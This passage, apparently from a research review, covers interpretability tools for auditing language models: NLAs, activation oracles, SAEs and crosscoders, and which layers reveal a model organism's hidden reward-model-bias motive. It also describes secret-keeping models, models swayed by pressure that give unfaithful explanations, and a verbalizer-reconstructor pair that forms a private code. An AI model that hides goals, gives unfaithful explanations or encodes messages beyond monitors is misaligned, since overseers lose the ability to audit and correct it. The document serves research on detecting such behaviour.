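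Chance may also have contributed to the difference, because NLAs for different layers come from separate training runs. Mentions of reward-model terms spiked halfway through the midpoint NLA's training, and the researchers couldn't explain why. An NLA's ability to surface a particular concept may fluctuate. But the deeper NLAs clearly detected the organism's individual biases, so poor overall quality probably doesn't explain why their output didn't mention the motive.

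### How often the auditing agents won

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the midpoint NLA to automated auditors. Each auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no information about the paper describing the organism. The agent could question the organism, inspect its activations with whichever tools it had, and submit a report. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two of the researchers had calibrated by hand on 22 examples.

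According to Anthropic's announcement of the NLA, agents without access to the organism's training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs when they had an NLA, and in less than 3% when they had only other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the organism to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found explanations describing the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

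These rates compare an NLA with other tools, so they do not measure the benefit of changing layers. The agent also failed to identify the motive in at least 85% of the runs where it had an NLA at a suitable layer. Some of those failures may have come from the prompts or tokens it chose, or from how it interpreted the explanations.

Whether an NLA helped depended on what else the agents could use. When they could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, so the NLA provided no benefit. Agents that could also search the later training data did worse, because they tended to assume the problem had started in that stage and looked mainly there. An NLA improved these agents' results.

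### How the researchers knew which layer to read

The choice of the midpoint layer had some basis, since Lindsey and colleagues had already found a reward-model-bias feature there. They also found that such features were often active at the token that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for the nine prompts.

In that earlier work, Lindsey and colleagues had an advantage that a real auditor would lack. They trained their transcoder on pretraining data that included the invented documents, and they recognized the feature because they knew about the study. The agents in the auditing game won without seeing the documents, but the choice of layer indirectly drew on those documents, a hint that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have.

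*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* adds that the researchers ran the two-thirds NLA first and trained the midpoint NLA after the first one had missed the central concept. If this commentator's account is right, the researchers could tell that the first NLA had missed something only because they already knew the answer. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen a series of apparently relevant explanations about chocolate and other quirks, and might well have stopped there, since nothing in the output would suggest that a common motive was missing. The commentary recommends that companies buying a model ask the vendor which layer its NLA reads and what data the vendor trained it on.

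### The SAE that failed at the same layer

Reading the right layer wasn't enough for every tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained an SAE at the layer just before the midpoint, again on general text without the invented documents. The SAE did not reliably raise the agents' success rate in any condition. It had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but the agents' reports cited no feature for the general concept of reward-model bias.

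The likely reason is the SAE's training data. In earlier work on the same auditing game, Bricken and colleagues found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the organism's own data, but failed with one whose training text left out the documents about the Oxford study. An SAE is unlikely to learn a separate feature for a concept that rarely appears in its training text.

The NLA began as a copy of the organism, so its weights already encoded some knowledge of the invented study. It may have produced the concept from that knowledge instead of reading it from the activation. The result at two-thirds depth counts against this explanation. If the deeper NLAs also began as copies of the organism, they had the same knowledge and still did not mention reward models.

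The SAE at the suitable layer and the NLAs at the unsuitable one thus failed in almost the same way. Both pointed to individual biases but not to the belief behind them. An auditor with only one of these outputs couldn't tell whether to change the layer or the tool.

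## Tools that read several layers at once

When nobody knows in advance which layer to read, it makes sense to use a tool that reads more than one. Researchers have built several such tools, and some also measure how far content spreads across a model's layers.

### An NLA with 28 inputs

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing started with a standard NLA that read layer 24 of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and had undergone 500 steps of reinforcement learning on web text. They then gave it activations from other layers without retraining it.

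One test used twenty organisms, each with its own secret word. The NLA described the activation at the token that opens the assistant's turn, and Claude Opus 4.8 guessed three words from the description. On six of the organisms (snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag), the guesses included the right word more often when the description came from an early layer than when it came from layer 24. This happened even though the NLA had trained only on layer-24 activations, which should have put it at a disadvantage on other layers. The researchers singled out these six because they showed this pattern. They are evidence that a layer two-thirds of the way through a model can be the wrong one to read, but weak evidence of how often it is.

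In the second test, the researchers added a vector for one of 58 concepts to the activations at layer 12, at every token position, and let the model compute the remaining layers as usual. The same NLA named the concept more reliably from layer 12 or layer 18 than from layer 24. By layer 24, the injected vector probably makes up a smaller share of the activation. Lawson and colleagues found that activations get longer with depth in the models they studied, so a vector as long as a typical layer-12 activation may be short compared with a layer-24 one. The model also wasn't specifically trained to preserve injected vectors, so this test is a weaker guide to content that the model produces itself.

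Bazzani and Mossing's multilayer NLA takes 28 activations from the same token position, one from each layer from 8 to 35. Its reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24:

loss = E ||h_24(t) − AR(AV(h_8(t), …, h_35(t)))||²

They trained it with three random seeds and compared it with three baseline NLAs. It recovered the six early-layer secret words more reliably and was more sensitive to the injected concepts. The researchers call the second gain unsurprising, since they inject the concepts at layer 12, which the new NLA reads. The gain on the secret words is better evidence, although they measured it on the six organisms they had chosen because early layers worked well.

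On the other evaluations, the multilayer NLA did about as well as the baseline or better. Some of these tested whether descriptions reveal facts about a text that Qwen3-8B seems to represent but reports poorly when asked, such as the period when a book was written or the native language of an essay's author. Another tested whether a description mentions a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had to answer without writing out any steps.

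Two evaluations did not improve under any of the changes that Bazzani and Mossing made to the NLA, including reading 27 more layers. One was guessing the age of a blog's author. The other used 876 cases in which Qwen3-8B got a multiple-choice question wrong after seeing a misleading hint. In half of them the hint had caused the error, and in the other half the model gave the same wrong answer without it. A judge had to use the NLA's description to decide which kind each case was. This is close to what an auditor wants to know, which is why the model answered as it did.

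### A reward for only one layer

The multilayer NLA reads many layers, but training rewards it only for rebuilding layer 24. Bazzani and Mossing worry that it leaves out useful content from other layers when describing that content does not help with the rebuilding.

In the two-bit example, suppose a verbalizer receives layer 10, which represents a and b, and layer 20, which represents only a XOR b, and the reconstructor has to rebuild layer 20. The text "the answer is 1" allows a perfect reconstruction. So does "a is 1 and b is 0", because a competent reconstructor can work out the answer from the bits. Training therefore doesn't favor the second text, although only that one shows an auditor what produced the answer. A text that mentions only a scores no better than one that mentions neither bit. Descriptions in these experiments were limited to 150 tokens and had much else to cover, so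 training would probably favor the shorter text.

If this is the obstacle, requiring the reconstructor to rebuild the other layers too should help. In the example, the text would have to convey both bits for the reconstructor to rebuild layer 10. Bazzani and Mossing tried this with layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 as targets. In one version, the reconstructor predicted each layer from a different one of its last five tokens. In the other, it predicted each layer from its own activation at the matching depth. Neither version showed a clear benefit over rebuilding layer 24 alone.

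This null result counts somewhat against their worry but doesn't refute it. Activations in early layers probably hold mostly information about the current token and its neighbours, so a reward for rebuilding them may mostly favour texts that quote the input. An auditor learns nothing from such quotes, because the auditor already has the input. NLAs are prone to quoting. When Bazzani and Mossing gave another version the activations at twelve consecutive tokens, its descriptions copied runs of 11.2 tokens from the source text on average, compared with 2.8 for the baseline.

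A different way of using earlier tokens had modest success. Adding a learned weighted average of all the preceding layer-24 activations to the multilayer NLA's input improved its descriptions of when a book was written and made little difference elsewhere.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is an explainer that answers questions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. The user supplies one or more activations, the number of the layer they came from, and a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" For the three open models, the oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software rescales each supplied activation v to the length of the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, and adds it:

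h′ = h + ||h|| · v / ||v||

Training used about a million examples, with questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task in which the oracle predicts the words before or after the activations it receives. For the open models, the activations came from layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the target's depth. Each query contains activations from only one depth, so an auditor needs three queries to cover all three.

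The oracles take much less compute to train than NLAs. Training one oracle for all three depths took 10 H100-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 processor-hours on the newer H200 for Llama-3.3-70B. The reinforcement learning for a single-layer NLA took 576 H100-hours on Gemma-3-27B, which is smaller than the Llama model.

The effect of depth depended on the question. On classification tasks, such as identifying the topic or language of a text, the oracles did well at all three depths, and also at 33% and 66%, which were not used in training. They did much worse at 0% and 10%. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is probably both because those layers contain less of the relevant content and because the oracles were not trained to read them.

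On models trained to keep a secret, the oracle gave better answers from activations at 50% depth than from those at 75%, whether the secret was a word, the user's gender or a hidden instruction encoded in the prompt. The oracle had been trained at both depths, unlike the NLA that Bazzani and Mossing applied to layers it wasn't trained on, so a lack of training at 75% doesn't explain the difference. The result also fits the organism whose motive was readable only near the midpoint. An auditor who tested candidate layers on easy classification tasks would have concluded that any of them would work.

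Even at 50% depth, the oracle identified the secret word in only 21% of cases when it received activations from the whole prompt, though the best earlier interpretability method managed 4%. Because the oracle wasn't trained to express uncertainty, it often answers when it has little evidence, so it may give the auditor a wrong word where an NLA would leave the subject out.

*Reading Between the Layers* proposes letting an oracle read several layers at once. It argues that representations change from layer to layer or are spread across several, so reading only one discards context that the oracle needs. *Building Better Activation Oracles* tested such oracles, and its two versions differ on whether the extra layers help. In the version on LessWrong, an online forum, the best single layer was at 62% of the model's depth, but feeding in layers 21 to 25 together worked better. The largest gain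 came on tasks that compare a model with its fine-tuned copy. The abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, describes the results as preliminary and negative. The extra layers reduced the training loss but did not substantially improve performance on downstream tests.

Both accounts could be right if the gains were small or limited to a few tasks. Lower training loss is weak evidence of such gains, since additional layers probably make it easier to recover the surrounding words, which is a large part of what an oracle learns to do. Five adjacent layers are also a weak test, because they share much of their content and could reveal little about something present at layer 10 and gone by layer 21.

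### How far features spread

SAEs that cover several layers can help show how much an auditor misses by reading only one. The all-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues treats each layer's activation as a separate training example, so it has one set of features for all layers and measures each feature's strength at every layer. For every token, the researchers calculated the share of a feature's total activity at each layer, then used those shares to compute the variance of the layer number. A feature that is active at only one layer has a variance of zero.

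A feature that is active at only one layer on each token can look spread across layers when tokens are pooled. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 4 on one token and only at layer 8 on another, with equal strength. The variance of its active layer is zero on each token but 4 when the two are pooled. Lawson and colleagues found roughly this pattern over 10 million tokens. A typical feature's pooled spread across layers was between 54% and 88% of the spread of all features together, but its spread on a single token was only about 1% to 10% of its pooled spread.

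Some of this pattern could come from content that changes direction, which this SAE would split between two features. To allow for that, the researchers also translated each layer's activations into a form closer to the last layer's before the SAE read them. The results stayed broadly similar, which suggests that the changes of direction this translation can undo are not the whole explanation.

A crosscoder handles such changes differently. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as an SAE that reads all layers together and produces one set of feature strengths for them:

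f = ReLU(W_1·h_1(t) + … + W_L·h_L(t) + b)

h_l(t) ≈ D_l·f + c_l

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_l contains the crosscoder's weights for reading layer l, and D_l contains each feature's direction at that layer, so a feature can have different directions at layers 10 and 30. If a model represents a test with the vector v in early layers and w in later ones, the all-layer SAE needs two features, while a crosscoder needs only one.

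In a crosscoder for an 18-layer model, most features were strongest at one layer and faded above and below it, though many faded gradually enough to remain substantial at most or all layers. Their directions were more stable than chance would predict but drifted a good deal, even where the features remained strong. A further experiment suggested that they drift because the part of a layer that processes one position at a time often passes a feature on in a new direction. The researchers ask readers to treat these preliminary results like a talk at a lab meeting. The results suggest that content lasts across more layers than the all-layer SAE indicates, but that a probe trained at one layer might not detect it at another.

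Later work gives a reason to doubt that crosscoder features span as many layers as their weights imply. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models with up to about 2 billion parameters. They set one layer's activation to zero at a time, measured the average relative change S_l in a feature's strength, and calculated

coherence = (S_1 + … + S_8) / max(S_l)

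A feature that depends on only one layer scores 1, and one that depends equally on all eight layers scores 8. For example, sensitivities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, with zeros at the other three layers, give a score of 2. Features in a standard crosscoder for Pythia-410M averaged about 2. The same features averaged above 7 when scored by the size of their directions at each layer.

A crosscoder trained on eight layers may thus work much like a tool that reads two. The content may still exist at other layers, since a crosscoder can read one layer and rebuild its neighbours if they contain nearly the same information. But many of the features that depended on one layer detected surface patterns such as digits or closing brackets, and on three of the four models the crosscoder's features were worse at classifying texts than those of ordinary SAEs.

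To counteract this, Demou and colleagues tied the weights for different layers together and hid each layer at random during training, with a probability of 5%. On Gemma2-2B, a judge model rated 3,319 features as meaningful, up from 405. Some of the new features, such as one for US states and cities, drew on nearly all eight layers. However, hiding layers penalizes features that rely on only one, so the features' wider spread across layers is partly a result of the training method. They also trained each variant only once.

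### Following a change from layer to layer

The cross-layer transcoder, which revealed the step from Dallas to Texas in Claude Haiku 3.5, is a restricted crosscoder whose features each read only one layer. Its main advantage is that it doesn't need a new feature at each layer for content that persists. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, two concepts last through several layers and combine into a third. Separate SAEs would use 13 features to represent this, while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

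According to the note, the causes given in the shorter description probably differ from those in the model, since a link from layer 1 straight to layer 10 can stand for something that the layers in between actively maintained. Cross-layer transcoders also don't capture the computation done by attention, which moves content between tokens.

In *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, Hao proposes a natural language transcoder, which works like an NLA but describes in prose the difference between the activation that enters a stack of layers and the one that leaves it. A first attempt covered all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and reached an FVE of 0.503. In an audit of 100 explanations, only 20 both made a plausible prediction of the model's next token and correctly stated which tokens the layers had promoted or suppressed. A difference taken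 over the whole model can't show where in the stack a change occurred. Narrower stacks might, but Hao hasn't tested them yet.

### What an auditor gains

The tools differ in how they combine layers, and each design leaves its own gaps.

| Tool | Layers behind one reading | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer NLA | 28 of 36 | the lowest eight layers, and content that doesn't help to rebuild layer 24 |
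| Activation oracle | one of three trained depths | anything the user doesn't ask about |
| All-layer SAE | one, but any layer | concepts encoded jointly by several layers |
| Crosscoder | all that it covers | the layer at which a feature appears in a particular text |
| Cross-layer transcoder | one per feature | computation done by attention |
| Natural language transcoder | first and last of a stack | the steps in between |

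Training an all-layer SAE takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE for every layer, and Lindsey and colleagues found that a crosscoder needed about twice the compute of separate SAEs to reach the same loss. But a crosscoder produces a shorter list of features to inspect, because it represents content that recurs at many layers as a single feature. That may matter more than compute to an auditor who has to label the features.

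A multilayer NLA mainly saves compute at run time. It produces one description of up to 150 tokens for each position, whereas running a single-layer NLA separately on layers 8 to 35 would produce up to 4,200 tokens. But the combined description doesn't show which layer its contents came from, as separate descriptions would. Separate readings also require no new training. An ordinary layer-24 NLA, applied to layers it was not made for, revealed the six organisms whose words were easier to read in early layers. Bazzani and Mossing's results don't show that the multilayer NLA finds more than separate readings would.

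The activation oracle is the most practical addition for Llama-3.3-70B, whose public NLA and SAE both read layers just above 50. Karvonen and colleagues have released a trained oracle for this model that can answer questions about activations from around layers 20, 40 and 60. An auditor can use it to check the lower half of the model for a goal, but only if she already suspects something specific enough to ask about.

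## The case that the fault lies in the reader, not the layer

Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA 28 layers to read instead of one, but its descriptions got no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. This result fits a third view, that the fault usually lies in the reader, which leaves out or misstates information in the layer it reads. If so, moving the reader to another layer would often not help.

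### Whether pressure changed the answer

In a self-published audit from August 2026, Sood asked a question much like Bazzani and Mossing's. The audit covered two released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. Each model answered every question twice, once as written and once with pressure towards a particular option. The pressure was a preference stated by a user with a short biography, a claim that most people in a survey had picked the option, or four example questions whose answers all had the same letter.

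A trial counted as swayed only if the model switched from the answer it gave without pressure to the one it was being pressured towards. Most of the questions came from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. Sood kept only opinion questions, because on a factual question the model might have changed its answer to correct a mistake.

The NLA described one activation, taken at the last token of the prompt that contained the pressure. Sood then used a simple classifier to predict facts about the trial from the words and word pairs in the description, and tested it on questions it had not seen. On the survey questions, it predicted the model's answer with an AUROC of 0.98 or better. It scored 0.814 and 0.922 on the direction of the pressure, where that was measurable. But it scored only 0.577 to 0.601 on whether the pressure had changed the answer, barely better than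 guessing.

Even this weak signal may come from the answer. A swayed model always chooses the favoured option, so the answer helps predict whether the model was swayed. Sood therefore ran the classifier on the answer alone, and also trained a linear probe on the activations the NLA had read.

| Type of pressure | NLA text | Answer alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's stated preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
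| Claim about a survey | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

The NLA text was no more useful than the answer, while the probe did better using the same activations. For the survey claim, a probe that used only one dimension of the activation still reached 0.765. This is a readout gap, because the content can be decoded from the layer the NLA reads but doesn't appear in its text.

As Sood stresses, the comparison favours the probe because it was trained to answer exactly this question, while the NLA wasn't trained for any particular question. The probe may also have detected a weak initial preference rather than the influence itself. A model with a weak preference is probably easier to sway, so the probe could predict the outcome even if the model never represents the fact that its answer changed. In that case, the NLA would have left out a useful clue, which is less serious than leaving out a fact the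 model represents.

The gap also varied a lot. It was small for stated preferences, where the single-dimension probe did no better than chance. On a separate dataset about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the NLA text predicted sway with an AUROC of 0.829 to 0.920, and the probe was less than 0.1 ahead. Sood suspects that this dataset is easier. It has only 32 distinct claims, so its trials share a lot of wording. Pressure also changed the answer in 47% of trials, compared with 6% to 23% on the survey questions.

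### A fact that training may not reward

Sood explains the gap by suggesting that training doesn't reward saying whether the pressure worked, because this may not help the reconstructor. To test this, the audit added a sentence to each of 200 descriptions from the sycophancy dataset and measured how well the reconstructor rebuilt the activation. One sentence said that the user's opinion had moved the model, another said that the model had reached its own conclusion, and a third was unrelated. If the reconstructor could use the fact, the true sentence should have helped more than the false one. The two did not differ significantly, and both led to worse reconstructions than the unrelated sentence.

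This null result is consistent with the explanation but only weakly supports it. The test used the dataset on which the descriptions already predicted sway well, so a true sentence may have given the reconstructor little new information. The reconstructor was also trained on text in the verbalizer's style and might not be able to use a plain statement about influence. Sood concludes that no verbalizer trained this way should be able to report the link, but a null result from one pair of sentences can't establish that.

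Many studies use a language model, rather than a word-counting classifier, to judge what an NLA's text reveals. Sood also tried this, showing a judge pairs of descriptions and asking which came from the swayed trial. The judge did well when an added sentence named the influence, and much worse without one. In another check, every swayed description contained a planted word that appeared in none of the others. The judge could have scored perfectly by noticing that word, but it chose correctly only 43.0% of the time for the Qwen NLA and 70.5% for the Gemma one.

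A judge that noticed the odd word would still need a reason to connect it with influence, and Sood accepts that the set-up may be partly to blame. Judges can be reliable on easier tasks. The grader that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to find signs of test awareness agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions those two had graded by hand. Still, an auditor who relies on a judge needs to check it on known cases, because it can miss something in the NLA's description.

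### Changing one claim at a time

NLAs also say things that are false. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined how much the reconstruction score depends on the specific claims in a description, using the released layer-20 NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The score is a rescaled cosine similarity between the true activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ:

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

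The floor is the average similarity between rebuilt activations and activations from the wrong texts, so r is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. For each specific claim c in a description z, a language model changed that claim to a false alternative and left the rest alone. The resulting drop in the score is

Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z with c changed)

Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the drop is larger than a chosen threshold. The NLA scored well on ordinary web text, at 0.84, but of 1,517 specific claims, only 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. Nearly all of these claims could have been different without much effect on the score.

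The score depended on the general subject of the text. Paraphrasing the descriptions preserved 89% of the score, while masking their content words preserved only 4%. A description can therefore score well if its subject is right, even when most of its details are invented.

The figure of about 2% is a lower bound on the share of claims that reflect the activation. The reconstructor is not very sensitive, so changing a claim may barely change the score even if the activation contains what the claim describes. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, a similar reconstruction-based test recovered the topic only 28% of the time. Careless edits inflate the figure. One language model often rewrote the text around a claim as well, which made grounded claims look about seven times as common. For the reported results, Dingeto used another model whose edits were valid 99.3% of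 the time.

Attempts to improve the reader helped little. Training the verbalizer with a reward for grounded claims raised the reward, mainly through merging and rearranging sentences, but the share of grounded claims in the audit did not rise. Having a judge choose the most truthful of five descriptions lowered the rate of false claims only from about 75% to 69%.

### Private codes

A false claim can also be grounded if the reconstructor has learned to rely on it. Dingeto found this in small models trained from scratch on templated stories, where a researcher can check every claim exactly. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description placed her at a market with a mirror and scored 0.94. Replacing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, while replacing "Mia", which was correct, lowered it by only 0.01.

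The verbalizer and reconstructor had apparently developed a private code, in which the wrong words carried information about the activation that their ordinary meanings did not. Such codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. The description would have misled a person about the place and the object, although the reconstructor used both words successfully.

To expose the codes, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the original pair's descriptions. For the parts of the story where codes had appeared, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the new reconstructor was not simply less accurate overall.

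The released NLAs and Anthropic's own show little sign of such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and that the reduction didn't grow during training. Paraphrasing the Qwen NLA's descriptions also preserved most of their score, which is further evidence against a code based on exact wording. The possibility of codes is a good reason to test a new NLA with a second reconstructor, but codes probably don't explain most of the false claims in existing NLAs.

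### Missing from the activation or missing from the text

Dingeto distinguishes two reasons a description may lack the right content: a readout gap, as in Sood's audit, and a storage gap, in which the activation doesn't contain the content.

The details that the released Qwen NLA missed were mostly absent from the activations it read. Linear probes on single activations recovered specific facts with about 6% chance-corrected accuracy, compared with about 18% for the general subject. The NLA is at fault for inventing details it couldn't read. But even a perfect verbalizer at layer 20 could not have supplied most of the correct details, and Dingeto's measurements at other layers suggest that reading a different layer would recover few of them.

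The 2% figure makes the audit look like stronger evidence against the reader than it is. An auditor who wants to know whether the model has a hidden goal doesn't need the NLA to name every person in a web page, and there is no obvious reason for the activation at one token to store those names. The audit shows that an NLA produces false specifics when it has none to report, which is a reason to distrust its output. It shows much less about how often the NLA leaves out something the activation does contain.

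The small models provide better evidence of that. In a second group of stories, set in a marketplace, a probe recovered some facts 55% to 72% of the time, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time. Dingeto then tried to close the gap by changing how the model under study was trained. During training, small linear predictors had to recover chosen content from one layer's activations, which pushed the model to keep that content decodable there. This worked almost perfectly in the story models, and new verbalizers stated the chosen content correctly nearly every time.

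The method worked only in part on Pythia-160M, a small model pretrained on ordinary text. The chosen content was a set of 64 words, and the activation had to show which of them had appeared recently. When a new verbalizer named one of these words, it was right 44% of the time, up from 6% without the extra training. At the same recall (the share of recent words found), a probe was right about 80% of the time, compared with 44% to 63% for the verbalizers. Neither a larger reconstructor nor a direct reward for truth closed this gap.

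Pythia-160M is the clearest case of a fault in the reader, because Dingeto had trained the model to hold the content at the layer the verbalizer read. But the model is tiny by current standards, and its verbalizer may be much weaker than one made from a large model. The improvement from 6% to 44% came from changing the model rather than the reader, and an auditor of a finished model can't change the model.

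### Identifying an activation without describing it

One argument is that we should expect NLA training to leave such gaps. Šekrst and Geld point out that a reconstructor needs only enough information to identify an activation, whereas an auditor wants to know what the activation does. They imagine a description which says that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning these words may already be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, training would not reward the description for including the claim about softening bad news.

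Replacing the claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt vector. This matters in an audit, where an NLA is attractive because it makes claims about what the model is deciding or planning.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes a similar argument and tests part of it on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's reconstructor stood in for a human auditor and scored each candidate description c by how close its reconstruction came to the true activation:

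score(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

This gave the stand-in an advantage over a person, who can't compare a description with the activation. The NLA's own description scored higher than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, but it scored higher than copies of itself with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time. With 35 conversations, the 95% interval for that figure ran from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the reconstructor may have done no better than chance.

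In one example, the description mentioned trademark compliance, and the altered copy said "copyright" instead. Changes like this, which made a claim false, increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by an average of 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

The geometry explains why one false claim costs so little. The reconstruction already missed the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing a single token moved it by about 1.6 degrees, in a direction almost at right angles to the existing error. Treating the two angles as the short sides of a right-angled triangle gives a new error of

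√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

which is an increase of 0.06 degrees. The change is too small, and in the wrong direction, to make much difference to the score. A more accurate reconstructor might respond more strongly, because the same movement would be larger in proportion to its error.

A private code probably doesn't explain the result. When an outside model rewrote the descriptions without changing their meaning, the reconstruction typically moved by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description. However, about 5% of the rewrites moved it by more than a quarter of that distance, and reading them doesn't show why.

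The 60.2% may understate how well the reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones. Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original description was true. Since NLA text contains many false claims, some comparisons were probably between two false claims and had no right answer. All the claims were also about the conversation's content, which an auditor can check by reading it. The experiment did not test claims about the model's plans or intentions, which might be easier or harder to verify.

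### Themes, repetition and other evidence

Anthropic's researchers described much of this problem when they introduced NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs make false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed roughly flat during training. They argue that an auditor can still learn a lot from the text if she reads it the right way.

They advise readers to trust themes more than details. On a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text didn't mention. Across many such texts, claims about themes were true more often than claims about details, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. This matches Dingeto's finding that the reconstruction score depends mostly on the general subject.

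They also give more weight to claims that recur. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they had also appeared at earlier tokens. Recurrence is weaker evidence than ten independent readings would be, because neighbouring activations are similar and could lead the verbalizer to repeat a mistake. Neither rule can reveal what the descriptions omit. A reader who looks for recurring themes in Sood's descriptions would correctly learn that the prompt contained pressure and what the model answered, but not whether the pressure caused the answer.

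Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried using the reconstructor to check individual claims. On average, deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the results were so noisy that they call the reconstructor a weak verifier. Šekrst and Geld doubt that it responds to truth at all. Deleting a false claim related to the text increased the error more than deleting an unrelated one, as expected if the reconstructor responds to closeness to the subject and true claims are usually the closest. They add that every deleted claim was about the input text, so the test didn't cover claims about the model's internal reasoning.

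The reply's last point is that an NLA should supply hypotheses for other methods to check. This worked with an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had come to represent the user as a native Russian speaker. That led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

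Researchers can also use the reconstructor to run experiments with edited descriptions. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers rewrote the NLA's description so that it mentioned a mouse. They reconstructed an activation from each description and used the difference to steer the model. It then dropped the rabbit rhyme about half the time, mostly in favour of "mouse" or "house". In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the model gave even ones because its prompt said that they would be rewarded. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering with the difference made odd answers more common.

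These experiments are good evidence that an NLA's text can describe something the model uses. The reward edit is more convincing, because the edited text didn't contain the answers it made more likely. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steering vector may act like a new instruction, so its effect doesn't show that the original activation was a belief about rewards. The NLA's signals of test awareness also rose and fell as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards suspicion, but Šekrst and Geld argue that a state representing only a prompt's artificial style could have behaved the same way.

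Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that independent evidence is scarcest where auditors need it most. Researchers can inspect training data to explain an odd habit of answering in Russian, but for a production model with a hidden goal, they have no known answer to compare with the NLA's text. Šekrst and Geld nevertheless suggest a test that uses Anthropic's own method. An auditor would edit the clause about what a state does, steer the model with the resulting difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies. This could test a motive that appears in the NLA's text, but not one that the text omits, because the auditor would have no clause to edit.

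## What a tool's silence shows: coverage gap, readout gap or unfaithfulness

When a motive is missing from an NLA's text, the omission is poor evidence that the tool is unfaithful. It is also poor evidence for a separate claim, that the model is hiding its reasons.

### Two charges of unfaithfulness

A tool's output is unfaithful when it misdescribes the activation, for example when the activation encodes a forest but the NLA's text sets the story in a market. Dingeto uses the word this way, judging one claim at a time, and does not consider whether a description captures what the model computes next.

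A model's explanation is unfaithful when the reasons it gives are not the ones that produced its answer. Researchers can show this without reading any activations. Sood recounts a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues pushed models towards certain answers, for instance by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same place. The bias influenced the models' answers, but the models wrote plausible justifications that didn't mention it.

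Suppose a model refuses a request and writes that the request is dangerous, while the NLA's text for layer 53 mentions only the refusal. The text contains nothing false, but it always leaves something out because it condenses thousands of numbers into a few short passages. The model's explanation may also be true, because the model could have represented the danger at a lower layer or at another token. But the text can't confirm that explanation, since the model may have refused because the request looked like a test, and the text could have left that out too.

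A contradiction gives the auditor more information than silence does. If the tool's text describes the model as considering the request harmless, and the model's own explanation contradicts this, one of the two is probably wrong, and she has a specific claim to check. Even a false claim about the input doesn't prove that the tool is unfaithful, since the model may have misread the input. For example, when the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the NLA's descriptions of a Russian-speaking user could have been accurate about the activation even if they were wrong about the user.

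### How far silence shifts the odds

Bayes' rule shows why a mention of a hidden goal in a tool's output is usually stronger evidence than silence. Suppose an auditor uses a tool that reads one layer to look for such a goal. The table gives invented numbers for her initial beliefs and for how often the tool's output would mention the goal.

| Where the model represents the goal | Before | Chance of a mention | After silence | After a mention |
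|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the read layer | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Only elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Nowhere | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

If p_i is the initial probability of a row and q_i its chance of a mention, the probability after silence is

P(i | silence) = p_i(1 − q_i) / Σ_j p_j(1 − q_j)

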